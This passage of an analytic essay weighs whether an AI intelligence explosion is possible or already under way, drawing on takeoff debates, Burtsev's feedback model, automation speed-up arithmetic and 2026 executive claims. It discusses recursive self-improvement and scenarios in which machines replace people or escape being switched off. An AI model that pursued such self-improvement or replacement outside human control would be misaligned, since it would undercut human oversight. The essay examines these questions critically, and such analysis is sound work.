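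Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. Agents can already divide a difficult task among copies of themselves and combine the results, and each copy can do the same with its own part. If this works, intelligence can grow through better organisation even when the individual models stay the same. They therefore want developers to put as much effort into institutions for AI agents as into the agents themselves. These institutions would have defined roles, like those of judges and lawyers in a court.

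Part of their evidence comes from an earlier study, in which two of them and their co-authors examined the written reasoning of individual models such as DeepSeek-R1. They found something like a debate, with different voices questioning and correcting one another. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the models became more accurate. The debates had emerged even though the developers rewarded the models only for correct answers.

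This is evidence that argument helps reasoning, but it doesn't count against a single powerful system. If one model can hold the whole debate by itself, it has the benefits of a society. The history also leaves out that human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years. Individual hardware therefore improved along with social life, and each may have driven the other.

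The present examples of AI societies are weak as well. Evans and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, as an early glimpse of what they expect. *Autoreflection* (2026) calls the site "a uniquely messy corpus", so it is hard to judge from its posts what such a society can do. Naam's review of parallel agents is more informative. It found that extra agents helped less with harder problems.

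The social view is strongest as a correction to the idea that only a single superhuman mind would matter. A company's many AI systems doing research are also a society, and the software loop could run through them. But a larger society does not always accelerate its own growth, so predicting an explosion from the social view still requires an estimate of returns to research.

### Does intelligence need biology?

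Some philosophers and scientists think minds depend on living matter. Searle objected that a perfect emulation might have no mind, and remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests that consciousness may depend on the processes by which living things keep themselves alive, such as metabolism. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch hold that consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, so a conventional computer would have almost none even if it simulated a human brain perfectly.

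These objections concern consciousness and have little bearing on capability. A simulated calculation still gives the right answer, even though a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Tononi and Koch's computer would behave exactly like the person whose brain it simulated, so it could do that person's job.

Chalmers has used gradual replacement, as in Moravec's operation, to argue that digital minds could be conscious. If chips replaced someone's neurons one at a time and did the same work, the person would keep saying that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that their experience could fade without their noticing. Hutter also believes that consciousness would survive the change of substrate. A critic can reply that the person's reports would show only that the chips do the neurons' work.

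An objection about capability depends on there being something that chips can't do, or can't do at a reasonable cost. Penrose's quantum processes are one candidate. A more modest one is that a neuron does far more computation than the usual estimates assume. If matching a brain took 10^19 operations a second, a thousand times the top of Hutter's range, one emulation would need about 10,000 chips and 14 megawatts, and Hanson's economy would be impossible with today's hardware. AI could still reach the same results by another method, as chess programs did.

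Consciousness matters much more for whether a change of substrate would be good. If Moravec's machines have experiences, they could be our descendants in a sense that some people would welcome. If they have none, they could still run a growing digital economy, invent things and replace us just as quickly, but nobody would be there to benefit.

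## Could a singularity happen without a single threshold, and has one begun?

Noah Smith writes on his blog Noahpinion that in Vernor Vinge's stories, AI becomes godlike almost immediately after its capability reaches a certain level. A real intelligence explosion might depend less on reaching a level of capability than on the share of AI research that machines do, or on how much each improvement helps produce the next.

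The usual ability threshold is an AI as good as an expert human researcher, which would matter mainly because a company could run so many copies of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models wrote about 500,000 tokens when given up to eight hours for a research task. If that counts as a researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

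The estimate assumes that an expert-level system costs no more to run than today's models. If the first one cost 10,000 times as much, the same chips would support only 2,000 AI researchers, and the leading companies already employ thousands of people. Reaching the threshold would then change little until the cost fell. AI abilities are also uneven. A system may surpass the best engineers years before it can judge which experiments are worth running, so there may be no single date on which it becomes as good as a researcher.

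### What happens as machines take over the work

Suppose AI takes over a growing share of AI research and does its part instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. If it does 90%, research goes ten times as fast, and if it does 99%, a hundred times. The speed-up is 1/(1 − s), where s is the automated share.

Each percentage point speeds up research more than the one before. Going from 50% to 51% makes research 2% faster, while going from 98% to 99% doubles its speed. If the share rose by ten percentage points a year, the speed-up would follow the p = 2 curve from the earlier table of growth exponents, reaching 2 in year 5, 10 in year 9 and infinity in year 10. Research would accelerate enormously even without feedback from faster research to better AI, although no share below 100% marks a turning point.

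The last tasks may well be the hardest to automate, though. If AI took over half of the remaining work every year, the automated share would be 50%, then 75%, then 87.5%. Research speed would double every year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

The table shows what happens when AI's part of the work takes some time, or when part of the project can't go any faster. In the last column, a year-long project consists of nine months of research and a three-month training run that nobody can shorten.

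| Share of research work automated | AI's part takes no time | AI works ten times as fast as people | AI's part takes no time, but the training run stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 | 4 |

Chan and colleagues describe four frictions, including long training runs. The simple example accounts for another, tasks that are hard to automate, because people still do those. It leaves out the other two: the need for compute and data, and the decline in research productivity as ideas get harder to find and more researchers duplicate one another's work.

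People also have to check what the machines produce, and it is hard to say what share of the work the machines have done. In April 2026, Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code. If coding were all of research, the formula would give a fourfold speed-up. According to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, Pichai, Google's chief executive, has since called the number "meaningless" because AI now affects every part of the code.

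### A threshold in the feedback

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, looks for the threshold in the feedback itself. His equation is

dx/dt = b · f(x) · e^Φ

Here x is AI's research capability, which he measures on a logarithmic scale by how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of tasks. The baseline pace b (Burtsev's r) covers what people and money contribute. The factor f(x) falls as research gets harder. Φ is the feedback, which increases as AI gets better at research. Φ depends on how capable AI was a time τ ago, because a company has to test an improvement and build it into a new system before it can help.

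Whether the feedback sustains itself depends on a ratio that Burtsev borrows in spirit from epidemics, the reproduction number:

R = χa/σ

In this formula, σ is the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises, and a is the rate at which rising capability would make research more productive if none of the benefit were lost. χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system. The effects of a small extra improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if R is below 1.

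Suppose that a is 3, σ is 2, and capability rises by 0.1. Harder research then slows progress by 18%. If half of the possible benefit reaches the next system, feedback speeds progress up by 16%, which isn't quite enough to compensate, and R is 0.75. If the company improves its testing so that 80% of the benefit gets through, feedback speeds progress up by 27% and R is 1.2, so the company crosses the threshold without making its AI more capable.

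This condition is closely related to the one from Jones's equation. If research gets harder at a constant rate, feedback is equally steady, and nothing is lost or delayed, R equals the returns to research, r. Burtsev adds losses and delay, and lets both sides of the ratio change as AI improves.

People might not notice when R crosses 1. When R is only slightly above 1, the effects of an improvement grow slowly, and progress looks like ordinary acceleration. Even with unlimited research effort, these effects can't grow by more than a factor of R in each delay. If R is 1.2 and the delay is half a year, they take almost two years to double. A company can also progress very fast while R stays below 1 if it keeps hiring people and buying chips.

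In his numerical examples, Burtsev places today's AI at x = 0, human-level AI (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He assumes that current methods can't take AI beyond x = 1, and that research becomes impossibly hard as AI approaches that limit. χ starts at 0.5 and rises smoothly towards 1, and the delay is half a year. Without feedback, AGI would arrive in 2050, roughly in line with surveys of experts. Only the feedback strength, a, differs between the rows below. The values of R follow from his formula.

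| Feedback strength (a) | Highest R | R at AGI | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

When a is 3, R rises above 1 but falls back below it well before AI reaches the human level. When a is 6, R is still 1.5 at that level. Feedback can therefore grow or fade at the same level of ability, which is Burtsev's main point.

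The table also makes his threshold look less important than he suggests. The case with a = 3 barely crosses it, yet AGI arrives 11 years earlier than it would without feedback. Even the case with a = 0.5, which never comes close, shortens the period between AGI and superintelligence by 19 years. Stronger feedback brings faster progress both below and above the threshold, with no abrupt change at 1.

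Burtsev offers these figures as illustrations, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ. His two fastest cases assume that R is already above 1, which Cunningham and colleagues' estimates don't support. A new kind of algorithm could raise the ceiling that he holds fixed, which would start another period of growth after the first ended.

In this model, an industry can cross the threshold even if no company would cross it alone, because companies learn from one another by reading papers, hiring each other's staff and using the same tools. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 by themselves, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together they have an R of 1.1, which is above the threshold, but a study of feedback inside either company would find that it fades.

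### Gradual and sudden takeoff

Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it a takeoff. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated it in 2008 on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought one project might find the right design, and its AI would then improve itself and overtake everyone else within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought capability depends on many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, more than any one project could produce. Projects would have to trade with and copy each other, so the whole economy would speed up together.

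Hanson predicted rapid change, with the economy doubling in weeks in his next growth mode. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about how concentrated the process would be. In Burtsev's terms, Yudkowsky expected strong feedback inside one project and Hanson expected it between projects. Burtsev's examples suggest that spreading the feedback across projects need not slow it down. In a scenario with three companies, the period from AGI to superintelligence lasts 2.8 years when they share a lot and 6.1 years when they share little.

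Christiano gave the gradual view a testable form in 2018. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would be rapid, because doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, about five times as fast as the world economy grew in the two decades before 2020.

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to change the economy. The standard objection is that human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in fairly modest ways, yet only humans built a civilisation. He replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build one, whereas AI developers try to make every version as useful as they can.

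That is a good reason to expect usefulness to rise gradually, but a weaker reason to expect a slow takeoff by his definition. In the simple automation example, AI takes over the work at a steady rate, but going from 90% to 99% automation raises the speed of research from 10 times to 100 times the original. If companies went from 90% to 99% in a few months, AI might improve enormously before the economy had four years to double.

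The economy could also pass many small thresholds at different times. Smith points out that businesses usually adopt a technology once it is useful enough to pay for itself. Productivity in that line of work then rises quickly before levelling off, as studies of electrification and computerised machinery found. Overall growth might look smooth even if one industry after another changed abruptly, much as a language model's overall error falls smoothly while it learns individual skills in jumps.

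Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," but he described the change as gradual. He thought people would soon take each new wonder for granted. He compared progress to a smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and he described AI's help with AI research as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement.

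The comparison with an exponential curve explains why people might live through an enormous change without noticing a break. It can't show that takeoff has started, because such a curve looks flat behind and steep ahead from every point on it, and someone could have made the same comparison in 1900.

### Claims that it has begun

A year later, other heads of AI companies were saying much the same. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quoted Altman as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". It also quoted Elon Musk, who had been making the claim since January, as saying "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity."

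Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. By that definition, Altman and Musk are probably right, at least about Anthropic, where the pace of progress has roughly doubled and METR attributes most of the increase to AI. But the definition is easy to meet, since computers have helped engineers design faster computers for decades.

Musk's reason is that AI is superhuman at many things, which is true but was already true of calculators and chess programs. Good's argument requires a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. Musk's evidence therefore doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun, and it doesn't bear directly on the other senses of "singularity".

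The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that none of these executives has defined the term. He considers several definitions and finds that current AI meets none of them. People haven't merged with machines, as Kurzweil expects them to, and they can still switch the systems off. He also mentions employers who cut jobs because of AI and then quietly hired people again. The rehiring is reasonable evidence that AI hasn't transformed the economy, but it is little evidence of how fast AI research is moving inside a few companies.

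Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, closed a presentation of Google's new products by saying that we are at the "foothills of the singularity". In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he explains that he uses "singularity" for "the era that we're in". No evidence could count against a singularity in that sense, so we can't learn from his claim whether AI is accelerating.

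Two other Google leaders spoke in October about recursive self-improvement (RSI) instead. Hindustan Times reports that co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and the model working "hand in hand" on the next version. Pichai said in Kantrowitz's interview *Sundar Pichai* that "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI" and described loops in which agents and researchers work together.

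The two remarks are compatible because Brin describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the broad sense, which allows people to remain in the process, while Pichai is talking about a process that would no longer need them. The same ambiguity affects a Gladstone AI report, also from October, in which most of the researchers interviewed expected RSI within three to twelve months, even though RSI in the broad sense had already started.

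Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, its newest model, found no significant overall speed-up of AI research, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. AI writes more than 75% of the working code at Google DeepMind, but people still have to correct about 88% of the changes. An internal index built from 92 tests has risen by 0.118 points a month since April, up from 0.091 before.

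That is 1.3 times as fast, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributes to more investment and computing power. A true speed-up of 1.3 times would be at the low end of what METR considers plausible for Anthropic, so the two companies' results may not conflict. But Google's results don't show that progress has accelerated, let alone that AI caused it.

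### The September paper and the October lecture

Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wrote in a personal capacity. They consider an intelligence explosion a serious possibility, but write that productivity gains from automating AI research "have not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger an intelligence explosion". They add that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching that threshold".

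They base that statement on Cunningham and colleagues' work, so it isn't a separate measurement. It does fit their definition of an explosion as years of progress within months, since doubling the pace only fits two years of progress into one. The researchers also acknowledge in a note that an explosion is "tricky" to define precisely enough to measure, so even people with full access to the data might disagree about when one began.

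They are more specific about what could follow full automation, using estimates of returns to research, r, that range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed the research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. In two of the three areas, though, the range of plausible values extends below 1, where the acceleration would fade.

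The year-and-a-half estimate also depends on setting λ at 1.4, which is unusually high. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas most economists expect extra researchers to get in one another's way. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about two years and eight months.

On 17 October, less than three weeks after the paper came out, Clark told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity "has now begun". In the lecture, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he uses the word for a period when AI speeds up science and technology as a whole so much that people struggle to keep up. His evidence is that AI has helped solve famous mathematical problems, design viruses, find possible drugs and operate laboratory equipment.

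The lecture doesn't contradict the September paper, because the lecture is about the pace of science and the paper is about AI improving AI. The lecture is closest to the accelerating-change sense of a singularity. Its examples show that AI can contribute to research at the frontier, sometimes with the central idea. But a list of discoveries can't show that science as a whole has sped up, since one could compile an impressive list for any recent year. Showing that would require comparing the rate of important results, or how quickly they turn into medicines and machines, with the rate before AI.

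Clark also quotes Vinge's line about the prediction horizon, the point where we must discard our models. The evidence that we have reached it is weaker still. Simple trend lines have continued to predict benchmark scores several months ahead, and Clark himself told the economists what to expect in the coming years.

### Does it matter whether progress becomes an explosion?

Smith once wrote on Noahpinion that little had changed "since we entered the intelligence explosion". People still drove to work and collected a paycheck, and productivity growth was decent but not amazing. In November 2026, he instead treated the explosion as an open question, but argued there that people in AI spend too much time on it.

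One of his reasons is that policy can't do much about an explosion. If one starts once AI reaches some level of capability, halving the pace of progress would only delay it, say from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. To prevent it, governments would have to stop AI progress. Vinge thought competition made that impossible, and Smith agrees, though Smith thinks a frightened enough world could slow progress. He also expects AI safety research to fall behind as soon as an explosion starts.

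This argument assumes that the threshold is a level of capability, which even slow progress would eventually reach. If the threshold is a strength of feedback, as in Burtsev's model, companies and governments can affect whether AI research crosses it. For example, they could require people to test each new model before it does research. That would lengthen the delay and might reduce the share of AI's work that reaches the next system. In the earlier example, lowering that share from 80% to 50% reduces R from 1.2 to 0.75. Competition would make such a rule hard to enforce, but it would be much less restrictive than a complete halt.

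Smith's other reason is that steady progress may be just as consequential. He points out that nobody counts AI's rapid progress in mathematics as an intelligence explosion. He expects that AI, progressing at its present rate, will surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years anyway.

He may be right about where progress leads, but its speed determines how long people have to respond. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to make vaccines and give them to one person at a time. If ten years of advances in biology arrived in one, vaccine factories would have a tenth of the time to prepare. Some of the measures Chan and colleagues propose, such as stronger medical defences and emergency plans, would be useful whether progress is fast or slow, so governments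 could begin them before anyone knows whether an explosion is coming.
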